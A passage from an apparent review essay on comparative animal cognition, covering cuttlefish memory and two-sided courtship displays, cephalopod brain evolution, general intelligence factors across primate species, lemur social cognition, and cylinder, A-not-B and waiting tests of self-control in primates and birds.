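The researchers then trained cuttlefish with crabs, shrimp and fish, and tested them with a new item. This time all five animals that finished the experiment chose correctly after three hours, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by guesswork. Billard and colleagues acknowledge that the cuttlefish might have picked whichever panel matched the sense most recently stimulated, which would require less memory of the event. They proposed presenting the animals with two items in a row, one to see and one to smell, then testing them on either one.

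Memory like this could help an animal plan, but it is weak evidence that the animal has the other abilities in the bundle, because rats and zebrafish have also passed tests of memory for what happened, where and when.

### A display with two sides

Male mourning cuttlefish can court a female while looking like a female to a rival male. Brown, Garwood and Williamson (2012), in *It pays to cheat*, observed males with a receptive female on one side and a single rival on the other. In 39 per cent of these cases, the male showed a courtship pattern to the female and a female pattern to the rival, which kept the rival from disrupting the courtship. Males never did this in other social settings. Amodio and colleagues suggest that the disguise works less well against several rivals, presumably because one of them could see the courting side. The 39 per cent figure measures how often males used the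 disguise, but it doesn't measure how many were able to use it or how often it worked.

The display fits Byrne and Whiten's concept of tactical deception, since males use it in a particular situation and it misleads a rival to their benefit. Lane and Clayton consider mating encounters like this the strongest case that cephalopods can judge what others can see. But they point out that a male could produce the display by responding only to where the others are, showing the male pattern on the side facing a female and the female pattern on the side facing a male. Barton and Barrett warn that researchers often project properties of the human mind onto cephalopods, and it would be easy to do that here.

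Cephalopods also change their disguise to suit the predator, whereas a moth can't change the eyespots on its wings. Young cuttlefish display false eyespots to predators that hunt by sight, but flee from those that hunt by smell. Observers have seen the mimic octopus imitate a sea snake only when territorial damselfish attacked it.

### How to tell deception from disguise

*Tactical deception in cephalopods*, a 2025 article in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*, proposes a framework for classifying deception. Many deceptive animals follow a fixed pattern or have learned a trick through conditioning. Others adjust their behavior to the observer's identity, point of view or apparent goals. Under the framework, this flexible deception counts as "tactical" only if it relies on higher-level cognition. That definition is narrower than Byrne and Whiten's, which also covers tricks learned through reward.

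By the narrower standard, mourning cuttlefish are only candidates. One test would be to put a rival close to a courting male but behind a barrier that blocks the rival's view. A male that responds only to the rival's position should still show the female pattern, while one that tracks what the rival can see should have no reason to. Schnell and colleagues reviewed the research in 2023 and found no experimental evidence that any cephalopod can take another's perspective. They added that nobody had formally investigated the mental processes behind these displays.

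There is some evidence that cuttlefish can learn to control their skin. Lane and Clayton describe an experiment in which cuttlefish got food if they changed their pattern within 15 seconds of an experimenter putting a probe into the tank. Over a month, animals in a black tank learned to do this, but those in a white tank only got used to the probe. So camouflage is probably not a pure reflex. But if reward can shape cuttlefish's patterns, reward might also explain their deceptive displays.

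Lane and Clayton propose an experiment that would test self-control and deception together. A hungry cuttlefish would face prey and a predator at the same time. To stay safe, it would have to keep up a disguise instead of switching to its usual hunting pattern.

### Why would such short-lived animals become intelligent?

A large brain takes a lot of energy to grow, and in vertebrates it usually comes with a long life in which to use it. Amodio and colleagues trace the cephalopods' unusual combination of large brains and short lives to the loss of their shells. About 530 million years ago, some snail-like molluscs began using their shells to float. Arms and a centralised brain seem to have appeared around the same time. About 275 million years ago, the shell moved inside the body in the ancestors of cuttlefish and squid, and disappeared in those of octopuses.

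Without an outer shell, these animals could live in many more places, but they were also much easier to eat. Finding food in new habitats and evading many kinds of predator favoured flexible behaviour. An animal that will probably be eaten soon does best to breed early, so lifespans became short. As evidence, Amodio and colleagues note that nautiluses, which kept their outer shells, live for up to 20 years. Some deep-sea octopuses, which have few predators, guard their eggs for more than 50 months.

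These cases support the link between predators and short lives better than the link between predators and intelligence. Several groups of sea slugs and their relatives also lost their shells and have short lives, but they evolved defences such as poison and never developed large brains. Amodio and colleagues reply that cephalopods already had fairly complex brains when they lost their shells, perhaps because they needed them to coordinate their arms. On that account, losing a shell favours intelligence only in an animal that already has a fairly complex brain. Researchers also disagree about the order of events. Lane and Clayton note that Mollo and colleagues put the evolution of complex cognition before the loss of the shell, in which case the loss could not have started it.

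Brown and colleagues, by contrast, took the two-sided display as evidence that social life played a key role in cephalopod intelligence. Amodio and colleagues accept that mating may have added to the pressure. Cephalopods compete with many rivals for mates during short breeding seasons, and a mate may try to eat them, so they can face hard social problems without forming lasting relationships.

Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 cephalopod species, correcting for shared ancestry. Species that live on or near the seafloor, where food tends to be richer and more varied, had larger brains for their body size than open-water species. Species found in shallower water also had larger brains. Schooling species did not have larger brains than solitary species, and their brains may be slightly smaller. Basava and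 colleagues had predicted this pattern from a mathematical model in which animals that learn by trial and error evolve larger brains where the skills they learn bring in more food.

This is good evidence against group living as the main cause, but it does not settle much of the dispute. Basava and colleagues classed species as solitary if they meet others only to mate, so their comparison could not test the effect of competition for mates. Their data on predators were too patchy to test Amodio and colleagues' main idea. Some species may also have moved into rich habitats because they already had large brains, rather than evolving large brains because they lived there. And we cannot infer from a larger brain that an animal can plan or deceive.

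### Tools and plans

Veined octopuses carry pairs of coconut shells across the seabed and assemble them into a shelter when they need one. This may involve both tool use and planning, since carrying the shells makes an octopus conspicuous and brings no obvious immediate benefit. Amodio and colleagues say that controlled experiments are needed to rule out the possibility that octopuses carry shells simply because shells have protected them before. The evidence for problem-solving is stronger. Octopuses have pulled L-shaped food containers out of crevices whichever way the containers faced, and Amodio and colleagues consider their performance too good to be trial and error.

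The closest thing to planning in cuttlefish is eating fewer crabs during the day once they have learned that shrimp will be available at night. Lane and Clayton do not count this as firm evidence of planning, because a cuttlefish that leaves a crab may just be following its current appetite. In another experiment, cuttlefish put a present need to hide ahead of a future need for food.

Of the abilities in the bundle, self-control has the best experimental support in cephalopods, though the evidence comes from only six animals. Deception in Byrne and Whiten's sense is well supported by observation. Tool use and planning are plausible, but simple learning could explain the evidence so far. Theory of mind has no experimental support. The common cuttlefish is the best candidate for a species with several of these abilities, since it can wait for better food and, according to Lane and Clayton,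 also uses the two-sided display. An animal can evidently have both abilities without a long life or lasting relationships. But nobody has shown that any cephalopod has the whole bundle, so it is too early to count cephalopods as another separate origin of it.

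## Do these abilities rise and fall together across species?

Apes, ravens and cuttlefish each have several of these abilities, but we need scores for many species on the same measures to tell whether the abilities correlate in degree. *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) compiles such scores for 62 primate species on five measures, including tactical deception.

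### Counting reports of clever behaviour

Reader and colleagues searched over 4,000 articles for reports of innovation (finding a new solution to a problem), social learning (picking up skills or information from others), extractive foraging (getting at concealed or embedded food, such as a nut in its shell) and tool use. The articles were published over 75 years, mostly in four primate journals. For tactical deception, the researchers used a collection of reports that Byrne and Whiten published in 1990.

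Raw counts of reports would mostly reflect how much each species had been studied. In *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*, Lefebvre (2013) notes that 60 per cent of recorded primate innovations come from the common chimpanzee. Reader and colleagues therefore estimated how many reports to expect from the number of articles on each species, and scored the species by how far it was above or below that estimate. They also removed most cases that counted towards two measures, such as a new way of using a tool, because counting the same event twice would create a correlation between the measures. They kept cases that overlapped with social learning, because the animal that learns a behaviour is not the one that invented it.

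All ten correlations between the five measures were positive, ranging from 0.51 (innovation and deception) to 0.74 (tool use and extractive foraging). A single factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation, compared with little more than 20 per cent if the measures had been unrelated. The table shows how strongly each measure loaded on that factor, before and after a phylogenetic correction.

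| Measure | Loading | Loading after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.88 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Extractive foraging | 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Social learning | 0.82 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Innovation | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Tactical deception | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Deception had the lowest loading, though not by much. Its correlation with tool use was 0.58, so species that use tools more often also tend to deceive more often. But only about a third of the variation in deception goes with variation in tool use (the square of the correlation, 0.34).

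These scores count how often observers reported a behaviour, so they are closer to measures of propensity than of capability. Reader and colleagues assume that frequency reflects ability, but they also predict that gorillas, which seldom use tools in the wild, will turn out to be able to use them in the right circumstances, as rooks did in captivity. Their measures also leave out planning, self-control and theory of mind.

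Observers may also be more likely to see deception in animals already known for being clever. This bias should be strongest for great apes, but Reader and colleagues got equivalent results when they left them out. That makes the bias less of a concern, though it doesn't rule it out, because baboons and capuchin monkeys are also known for being clever.

### Allowing for shared ancestry

After the phylogenetic correction, the single factor accounted for 53 per cent of the variation instead of 65, so the primate family tree alone can't explain the pattern. Deception showed the largest drop. The factor's share of the variation in deception, which is the square of its loading, fell from 55 per cent to 30.

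Reader and colleagues then added diet breadth, the percentage of fruit in the diet and social group size to the analysis. With the phylogenetic correction, the eight variables produced two factors. Tool use, social learning and extractive foraging loaded heavily on the main factor. Group size loaded on the other factor at 0.73 and fruit at -0.73. Deception loaded about equally on both, at 0.51 on the main factor and 0.52 on the other.

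The factor that deception shares with group size might reflect a separate "Machiavellian" component of intelligence, a talent for outwitting companions that is useful mainly in large groups. Reader and colleagues warn against making too much of it. Deception still loaded on the main factor, and their other analyses showed no such split. However, some of those analyses left out group size, so they could hardly have revealed a factor built around it. Deception was also the only one of the five original measures that correlated significantly with group size, at 0.30, and species' scores on the general factor had almost no relation to group size. Together, these results are weak evidence that deception is partly tied to social life.

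### Four separate rises

Reader and colleagues gave each genus (a group of closely related species) a score on the general factor and mapped the scores onto the primate family tree. Apes, capuchins, baboons and macaques scored highly, but many of their close relatives did not. In the simplest history that fits this pattern, high general intelligence evolved four times. If it had evolved once in the common ancestor of apes and Old World monkeys (the monkeys of Africa and Asia), several lineages would have had to lose it.

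Lefebvre puts the number at three or four because baboons and macaques are fairly close relatives. Capuchins are the clearest separate case, since their lineage split from the other three groups more than 40 million years ago.

Even so, these four cases have far more in common than a crow and an ape do. All primates inherited the same basic brain and have some capacity for learning and innovation. The four lineages show that several abilities can repeatedly increase together from a similar starting point, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen from a very different one.

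A high score on the factor doesn't guarantee a high score on every measure. According to Lefebvre, capuchins do somewhat worse on social learning than on innovation and tool use, while macaques do slightly better on social learning. Scores also don't rise steadily with closeness to humans. Apes scored highest on average, but Reader and colleagues found no significant difference between monkeys and prosimians (lemurs, lorises and their relatives). Their data included only eight prosimian species, however.

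In birds, too, species with many recorded innovations tend to have many recorded uses of tools. Lefebvre's group has collected more than 2,300 bird innovations, and the genus that contains crows and ravens has far more than any other after adjusting for research effort. So abilities rise together outside primates as well, but a link between innovation and tool use is no evidence about whether deception rises with them.

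### Laboratory tests give a similar ranking

Field reports come from uncontrolled conditions, so it helps to compare them with experiments. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, combined published experiments on 24 primate genera, which used 30 procedures to test nine kinds of problem. For example, animals had to pull whichever of several crossed strings was attached to food, move food around the bends of a wire, pick the odd one out of three objects, or remember where food was after a delay. Deaner and colleagues pooled results only when the procedures were nearly identical, then ranked the genera on each procedure.

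They analysed the rankings with a model in which performance has three parts:

Z = θ + η + ε

Here Z is how well a genus does on one procedure, θ is its general ability, η is any special strength or weakness at that kind of problem, and ε is error. Fitting the model means finding values of θ and η that make the observed rankings likely. If primates had unrelated skills, the values of η should be large.

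None of them differed significantly from zero. General ability alone correctly predicted 194 of the 229 comparisons between pairs of genera, or 85 per cent, when guessing would get about half right. Adding the special strengths and weaknesses did not improve on this. The model would probably do less well on new comparisons, because Deaner and colleagues fitted it to the same comparisons it predicted. The 85 per cent is a share of correct predictions, though it is sometimes misread as the share of variance that a general factor explains. We therefore can't compare it with the 65 per cent from the field reports.

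The great apes did best overall. Deaner and colleagues considered whether apes merely had better hands or eyes. In many of the tests, though, an animal only had to uncover one of several food wells, which nearly all the animals mastered in practice trials. Macaques see about as well as apes but still did worse on most procedures.

The field and laboratory rankings agree reasonably well. Reader and colleagues found that their factor correlated with the laboratory scores at about 0.6, and at about 0.5 after correcting for shared ancestry. The factor is therefore probably not just a product of what field observers chose to report.

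However, none of the nine kinds of problem was social, so the laboratory evidence doesn't directly support including deception in the bundle. Deaner and colleagues mention that chimpanzees, mangabeys and ring-tailed lemurs have each been given a version of a test of deception over hidden food, and that the species that ranked higher elsewhere performed with more sophistication, but this is a comparison of only three species. They also mention that chimpanzees could work out what a rival sees, whereas capuchins failed a similar test. If that result is right, the capuchin lineage reached high general intelligence without an ability that would be very useful for deceiving others.

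### General intelligence or separate modules?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether animals have general intelligence or only a set of modules, specialised mechanisms that each evolved to solve one kind of problem. A bird that stores food, for example, may have an exceptional memory for places without being cleverer in other ways. In the strictest sense, defined by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a module works quickly and automatically, without using what the animal knows from elsewhere. Optical illusions, for example, still fool people who know how they work. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence for both views.

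Evolution can add or alter a module without disturbing the others, and each module quickly and reliably solves a problem that every generation faces. An animal that relies on general intelligence has to work out what to pay attention to and which of countless possible responses to try, and it may need a lot of brain tissue, which takes a lot of energy to maintain. But it can deal with problems that its ancestors never met.

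Burkart and colleagues doubt that modules evolve as easily as their supporters think, because brains mostly seem to gain new functions by reusing existing tissue. *Darwin in Mind* criticises the view that the mind consists entirely of modules, and gives associative learning as an example of a general mechanism. One simple rule of associative learning has helped explain how honeybees forage, goldfish avoid unpleasant events and people draw inferences.

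Learned skills can look like evolved modules. People who have practised algebra for years can solve an equation quickly and without effort, even though humans didn't evolve to do algebra. Burkart and colleagues call skills like this secondary modules. Chimpanzees from tool-using communities see a stick as a possible tool, but genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't, so Burkart and colleagues think this skill is also a secondary module. Learned skills should vary between individuals and populations, while evolved modules should be much the same throughout a species. A specialised skill in one animal is therefore poor evidence that its species evolved a module for it.

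Tool use and deception correlate across primate species, which is strong evidence that they don't depend on modules that evolved entirely independently. The correlation could come from a shared process, or from separate modules that evolved together under shared pressures. Reader and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't rule out the second explanation, and they suspect that primates have both general and specialised processes.

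### Species with uneven abilities

*Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* rejects the idea that cognitive skills come in a general bundle, and argues that researchers expect them to cluster only because they do in humans. One of its examples is following a pointing finger to hidden food. Domesticated animals can do this, but apes generally can't unless they have had a lot of contact with people. This is unsurprising, since apes compete for food and have little reason to tell one another where it is.

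Examples like this show that clever species are not good at everything, but abilities could still be related. If two abilities had a correlation of 0.58 and their scores were normally distributed, about 30 per cent of species would be above average at one and below average at the other. We should expect many uneven species even if a general factor exists. To settle how much of the variation is general, researchers have to measure general and specific differences in the same animals.

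*A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) examined this question in 99 animals from four species of great ape and three species of monkey. Each animal had taken up to 17 tasks of four types. They had to hold back a tempting response, remember where food was, keep track of food as cups changed places, or choose the cloth or string that would bring food within reach.

Differences in species' overall ability and in their strengths and weaknesses at particular types of task each accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in performance. Capuchins, for instance, did better than long-tailed macaques at holding back a response but worse at tracking food under moving cups. Orangutans did especially well at holding back, and spider monkeys at choosing the right cloth or string. The other 66 per cent of the variation was error, which is unsurprising given that some tasks gave each animal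 only one to three trials.

Deaner and colleagues found no such specific strengths. Amici and colleagues tested whether this was because the earlier work ranked whole groups instead of using results from individuals. When they reanalysed their own data as rankings of species averages, specific strengths accounted for 32 per cent of the variation and general ability for 24 per cent, so the use of rankings does not explain the difference. They think the choice of tasks explains it better. Deaner and colleagues had almost no tests of inhibition, and they included tool use, at which great apes are known to excel. Difficult tasks may also need several skills at once, which would make results on different tasks look more alike.

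In this study, different people tested different species and some of them ran only one type of task, so a species' apparent special strength could partly reflect who tested it. When Amici and colleagues analysed only the three monkey species, which one person had tested, specific strengths still accounted for 13 per cent. A general factor and specialised skills both seem to be real, and their relative sizes depend a good deal on which tasks researchers choose.

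### Lemurs that outwit people

If social life favours only social skills, species from larger groups should do better on social tests but no better on others. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) tested this with six lemur species. Lemurs suit the question because species that live in larger groups don't have larger brains, whereas in monkeys and apes they often do.

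In the social test, a lemur could try to take food from either of two people. One person could see the food and would snatch it away. The other couldn't see it, because they had their back turned, were facing to the side, or had a headband over their eyes. Overall, the lemurs chose the person who couldn't see the food 68 per cent of the time when that person's back was turned and 62 per cent when they were facing to the side. When the person wore the headband, the lemurs did no better than chance.

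Ring-tailed lemurs, which live in groups of about 16, chose correctly 75 per cent of the time across the three conditions. Mongoose lemurs, which live in groups of about three, did so 55 per cent of the time. After correcting for shared ancestry, MacLean and colleagues estimated that success was about 1.7 percentage points higher for each additional group member. Without the ring-tailed lemurs, group size predicted success only when the person's back was turned.

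The other test was the cylinder task, which measures motor inhibition. The lemurs reached around the transparent wall on 55 per cent of trials, and a species' group size did not predict how often it did so. Ruffed lemurs scored highest on this task and lowest on the social one.

This is limited evidence that a social skill can improve without a general improvement. With six species, the study could detect only a strong relationship, and the species did not differ significantly in their overall scores on the cylinder task, which left little variation for group size to explain. The task is also a narrow test of inhibition, and MacLean and colleagues note that the animals watched a person put the food in, so it wasn't wholly non-social.

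The result fits the field reports, which give some evidence that deception is partly related to group size. Taking food from someone who can't see it is similar to deceiving them. But primates with a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, also deceive more often, so social life is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### From species to individuals

A correlation across species can be absent or reversed within a species. Larger mammal species generally live longer, but large dogs tend to die younger than small dogs. Similarly, species that use more tools may deceive more, even if the best tool users within each species are no better at deceiving than the rest.

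In MacLean and colleagues' study, 26 lemurs completed both tests, and the correlation between the two scores was -0.07. With so few animals, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.4 to 0.3. That range rules out a strong link between the two skills in individuals, but not a weak one.

Other batteries of tests have often found a general factor within a species. In the studies that Burkart and colleagues review, one factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in performance among 30 rhesus macaques on six tasks, and 22 cotton-top tamarins also showed a general factor across 11 tasks. According to Flaim and Blaisdell, most bird species tested show something similar, but song sparrows don't.

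The results for chimpanzees conflict. According to Burkart and colleagues, Herrmann and colleagues gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found no single general factor in either group. Hopkins and colleagues later gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from nearly the same battery and did find one. Genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in the chimpanzees' general scores, and the results held up when most of the animals were retested two years later. Tests of human abilities almost always produce a general factor, so the failure to find one in children suggests a problem with the battery or the analysis. But human test batteries seldom include social tasks. *Behavioural Phenotypes and the Structure of Human Cognition* reports that introspection, imitation and cooperation appeared independent of one another in a sample of people, though it notes that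 noisy data may explain this.

Deaner and colleagues proposed using individual differences to find out why abilities correlate across species. A shared process becomes more likely if the same individuals do well at everything, but if different individuals do well at different things, the species probably evolved several distinct abilities under similar pressures. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, which reports the tamarin experiment, makes much the same case for testing individuals.

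But a general factor within a species doesn't prove a shared process either. Burkart and colleagues describe a model in which abilities begin separately and help one another develop. For example, a young animal with a good memory learns more from exploring, and exploring exercises its memory. By adulthood all its scores are high, although no single process produced them. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) replied to Burkart and colleagues that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction from which we can't infer how minds work or how they evolved.

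That objection is right about the statistics, but experiments can add evidence that correlations can't. Training the working memory of mice (their ability to hold information in mind while using it) raised their general scores, mainly by improving their attention. We should expect this if attention is part of a process that many tasks share. The process may still differ between species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that associative learning matters more in other animals' test scores, while humans are more likely to work out rules. Two species could then have equally large general factors for different reasons.

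A general factor also depends on which individuals or species researchers compare. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that the factor describes the sample and doesn't measure how general any one individual's abilities are. This applies to AI models as much as to animals.

None of the within-species studies that Burkart and colleagues list measured deception, so the evidence that deception correlates with other abilities comes almost entirely from comparing species. We don't know whether, within a species, the animals best at solving problems are also the best at deceiving.

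## Does self-control come with a bigger brain?

The evidence that abilities rise together across primates mostly leaves out self-control. MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Self-Control*, tried to fill this gap by giving the same two tests to 567 animals from 36 species, from sparrows to elephants, including 23 primate species and seven bird species.

### Two tests of holding back

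In the cylinder task, the experimenter fixes an opaque tube, open at both ends, to a base and sets it side-on to the animal. The tube is wide enough for the animal to reach food in the middle but too narrow for it to climb inside. The animal watches the food go in and practises until it has gone straight to an open end in four out of five consecutive trials. The experimenter then swaps the tube for a transparent one of the same size and runs ten more trials. A trial counts as correct if the animal goes to an end first and as an error if it touches the wall of the tube first, though it gets the food either way.

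The A-not-B task comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget's research on infants. In MacLean and colleagues' version, three containers stand in a row. The experimenter hides food in container A, at one end, and lets the animal find it there three times. On the fourth trial, the experimenter again puts the food in A but then moves it to container B, at the other end, while the animal watches. The animal passes if it searches B first. Each animal gets only one test trial.

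Species with bigger brains generally did better. After a correction for how closely the species are related, absolute brain volume accounted for roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the variation between species in cylinder scores and in the average of the two tasks. Brain volume relative to body size accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the average. MacLean and colleagues suggest that a larger brain has more neurons and more room for new specialised areas. The A-not-B results fit the pattern less well. The elephants had the biggest brains and the lowest score, and the link with brain volume was strong only when the researchers left them out.

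Among primates, species that eat more kinds of food also scored higher on the self-control tests. Brain volume and diet breadth together accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in the average score, and diet breadth had the larger independent effect. However, only about 15 primate species had taken both tests. Social group size and the percentage of fruit in the diet did not predict the scores. The link with diet breadth may exist because animals that can hold back an impulse are better at finding and exploiting new foods, or because a broad diet helps a species feed a large brain.

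Primate species that scored well on the two self-control tests also scored higher on all five of Reader and colleagues' field measures, including tactical deception. So whatever the two tests measure tends to occur with deception across primates. But the field measures all correlate with one another, so this does not establish a special connection between self-control and deception.

### Small brains with high scores

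None of the seven bird species belonged to the genus of crows and ravens, so Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, 2016). Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin later gave it to 33 great tits, which weigh about 18 grams (*High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, 2018). The table compares both sets of results with some from 2014.

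| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 96% | 67 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 |
| Great tit (used to clear cylinders) | 80% | 0.4 |
| Western scrub-jay | 77% | 2.9 |
| Zebra finch | 52% | 0.4 |
| Song sparrow | 27% | 1.1 |

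Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, whose brains are more than 90 times as large. Absolute brain size therefore cannot explain differences between birds and mammals. It did predict scores among the ten bird species with data in 2016, a contrast that Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, thought reopened the debate about brain size and cognition. The great tits then weakened the pattern among birds as well. (Their figure in the table covers only the telencephalon, the largest part of the brain, so it somewhat exaggerates how small their brains are.)

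The great tits' scores depended heavily on experience. Two days before training, Isaksson and colleagues put a clear cylinder in the home cages of 11 birds, a flat clear wall in the cages of another 11, and nothing in the cages of the rest. The birds used to cylinders got 80 per cent of trials right. The other two groups did equally well, averaging 61 per cent. This 19-point gap was almost as large as the gap between the birds used to cylinders and ravens.

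An animal that has never met a clear tube may peck at it because it doesn't know that the wall is solid, rather than because it is impulsive. The crows, ravens and jackdaws had lived with transparent objects since they were young. But when Kabadayi and colleagues examined the individual trials from 2014, they found that four of the seven bird species had improved over their ten trials, as if they were still learning about the tube. Some of the gap between corvids and sparrows may therefore come from how people kept the birds.

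Parrots' brains are about as large as those of crows and ravens and just as densely packed with neurons, so parrots should do well on the cylinder task if the number of neurons is what matters. In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor?* (Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues, 2017), 38 parrots from four species averaged only 45 per cent, though they had spent two months working with people through a clear panel. Some of their errors looked more like exploration, since the birds touched parts of the tube away from the food. When the researchers stopped counting those touches as errors, the score for great green macaws rose from 59 to 77 per cent, but the score for African grey parrots rose only from 34 to 35.

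### What do the tests measure?

Beran objected that neither test in the 2014 study measures self-control, since neither offers a lesser reward to turn down. Capuchin monkeys scored 96 per cent on one of those tests, the cylinder task, but in a different test they often chose a larger, delayed reward over a smaller one and then failed to wait for it. The experimenter added food piece by piece until the monkey began to eat, and many capuchins ate so early that they got less than the smaller option offered.

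This confusion affects much research, because nearly a third of the papers that Loyant and colleagues reviewed in 2025 used the cylinder task or a variant. The reviewers suggest that inhibitory control may be several separate abilities, in which case one quick test cannot measure them all. The great tits illustrate their concern about validity, since the same test measured knowledge of clear plastic in some birds and inhibition in others.

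The A-not-B task has its own problems. It has only one trial, so each animal can only pass or fail. Kabadayi and colleagues point out that searching the middle container counted as a failure of inhibition, although the animals had never found food there and had no habit to suppress. New Caledonian crows failed the task until they had practised following a human hand.

In *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) reanalysed published results from seven primate species on five tests of inhibition, and reached nearly the opposite view from Beran's about the A-not-B task. The A-not-B task and a waiting task loaded on one factor, and three tests that involve reaching around or past an obstacle loaded on another. Dunbar and Shultz therefore count the A-not-B task as a measure of self-control, and the cylinder task as a measure of understanding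 cause and effect. Seven species are too few for much confidence in this grouping.

Dunbar and Shultz then compared A-not-B scores with the one-in-three chance of picking the right container at random, and found that only monkeys and apes did better. They concluded that, among the animals tested so far, self-control is unique to monkeys and apes. They connect it to the frontal pole, a region at the front of the brain that other animals lack.

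The evidence for this is thin because no more than four bird species had taken the A-not-B task, too few to detect success unless it was very consistent. The conclusion also conflicts with evidence that crows, parrots and cuttlefish can wait for better food. Dunbar and Shultz acknowledge that cuttlefish do well at waiting but treat it as a foraging skill, even though a waiting task is one of the two tests they use to define self-control.

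Dunbar and Shultz add that brain size predicts performance only in monkeys and apes. That holds for the A-not-B task, but on the cylinder task, MacLean and colleagues found that brain volume also predicted scores among non-primate species.

The two teams also disagree about social life. In the reanalysis, species with higher A-not-B scores tended to live in larger groups and travel farther each day, but scores did not correlate with fruit-eating or the size of a species' range. Dunbar and Shultz suggest that animals need self-control to keep a group together, because each has to stop feeding when others move on. But they did not test diet breadth, the feeding measure that had predicted the scores in 2014. They also did not correct for phylogeny, saying that earlier analyses had found no effect of ancestry, although MacLean and colleagues had reported that close relatives mostly had similar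 scores. The evidence for a link with group size is therefore weaker than the evidence for a link with diet breadth, though both rest on few species.

### Waiting for something better

Tests of waiting come closer to what Beran means by self-control. In an exchange task, the experimenter gives the animal a modest piece of food and later offers to swap it for something better if the animal hasn't eaten it. A bird may have to hold the food in its beak the whole time. *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* (Brucks, Petelle and colleagues, 2021) lists the longest delays various species have tolerated in such tests. Carrion crows waited up to 640 seconds, long-tailed macaques 600 and chimpanzees 480. Ravens, capuchins and kea (a New Zealand parrot) each waited up to 160, and Goffin's cockatoos 80.

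These figures make it hard to argue that waiting requires a large brain, but they are too rough to rank species. They depend on the most patient individuals and on the details of each test. The cockatoos that waited 80 seconds for better food waited only 20 for more of the same food. One African grey parrot waited 15 minutes when a person told it to, while three others failed to wait for a growing pile of food. Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, also found that researchers had tested few corvid and parrot species and that most of those live in groups, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of social life.

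Even within primates, the role of the brain is unclear. Beran describes a comparison of 13 primate species by Stevens, in which a single factor combining body mass, absolute brain size, lifespan and range size predicted how long a species would wait, while group size and relative brain size did not. Large primates tend to have large brains, long lives and large ranges, so we can't tell which of these makes them patient. They may wait longer simply because a big body burns energy more slowly and can go longer without food. But Dunbar and Shultz reanalysed the same waiting times and found that they correlated with group size.

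Brucks and colleagues avoided some of the problems with comparing species by giving one test to 28 parrots of the four species that had done badly on the cylinder task. A slowly turning tray carried two pieces of food towards the bird. A sunflower seed arrived after five seconds and stayed within reach. A piece of walnut, which the parrots preferred, arrived between 5 and 60 seconds later. If the bird took the seed, the experimenter pulled the tray away. When the walnut came first, or when both pieces were seeds, the parrots nearly always took the first piece, so they had not merely learned to wait.

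| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Average longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| African grey parrot | 34% | 29 seconds |
| Great green macaw | 59% | 20 seconds |
| Blue-headed macaw | 33% | 12 seconds |
| Blue-throated macaw | 51% | 8 seconds |

African greys waited longest, although they had been among the worst at the cylinder task. This gives some support to Beran's distinction between the two abilities, but the greys were only a year old when they took the cylinder task, and they worked with a different person than the macaws did in the waiting test. With only four species, a modest relationship between the two abilities could also easily go unnoticed.

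Waiting is sometimes the worse choice, because another animal may take the food or a predator may appear. Miller and colleagues note that children give up sooner when their surroundings have proved unreliable. An animal that takes the seed might be unable to wait, or it might have learned that promised food often doesn't arrive. Waiting tests therefore measure propensity as well as capability.

### Are patient animals better at other things?

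The cuttlefish that waited longest for shrimp also learned fastest, and chimpanzees with more self-control do better across 13 other tasks. Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton (2022), in *Waiting for a better possibility*, looked for the same link in ten Eurasian jays. The jays could take bread or cheese from an open drawer, or wait for another drawer to open with a mealworm inside. When the food available immediately was their second favourite, each bird's longest wait ranged from 20 to 320 seconds. The average was 72 seconds, or about 44 without one bird, Jaylo.

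The jays had already taken five tests, covering memory for places, keeping track of hidden objects and three kinds of learning. Birds that waited longer ranked higher on these tests. The correlation between the rankings for waiting and test performance was 0.96 when the alternative to the mealworm was the bird's second-favourite food and 0.72 when it was the third-favourite. A bird that learned quickly might have understood the drawers sooner, but Schnell and colleagues point out that four of the five tests did not directly measure inhibition. They conclude that patience and intelligence in jays share some common basis.

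Something other than intelligence may explain why jays that scored higher also waited longer. A single factor accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the jays' five test scores, far more than is usual in humans or mice. As with the cuttlefish, some jays may just have been calmer during testing, which could have raised all their scores and lengthened their waits.

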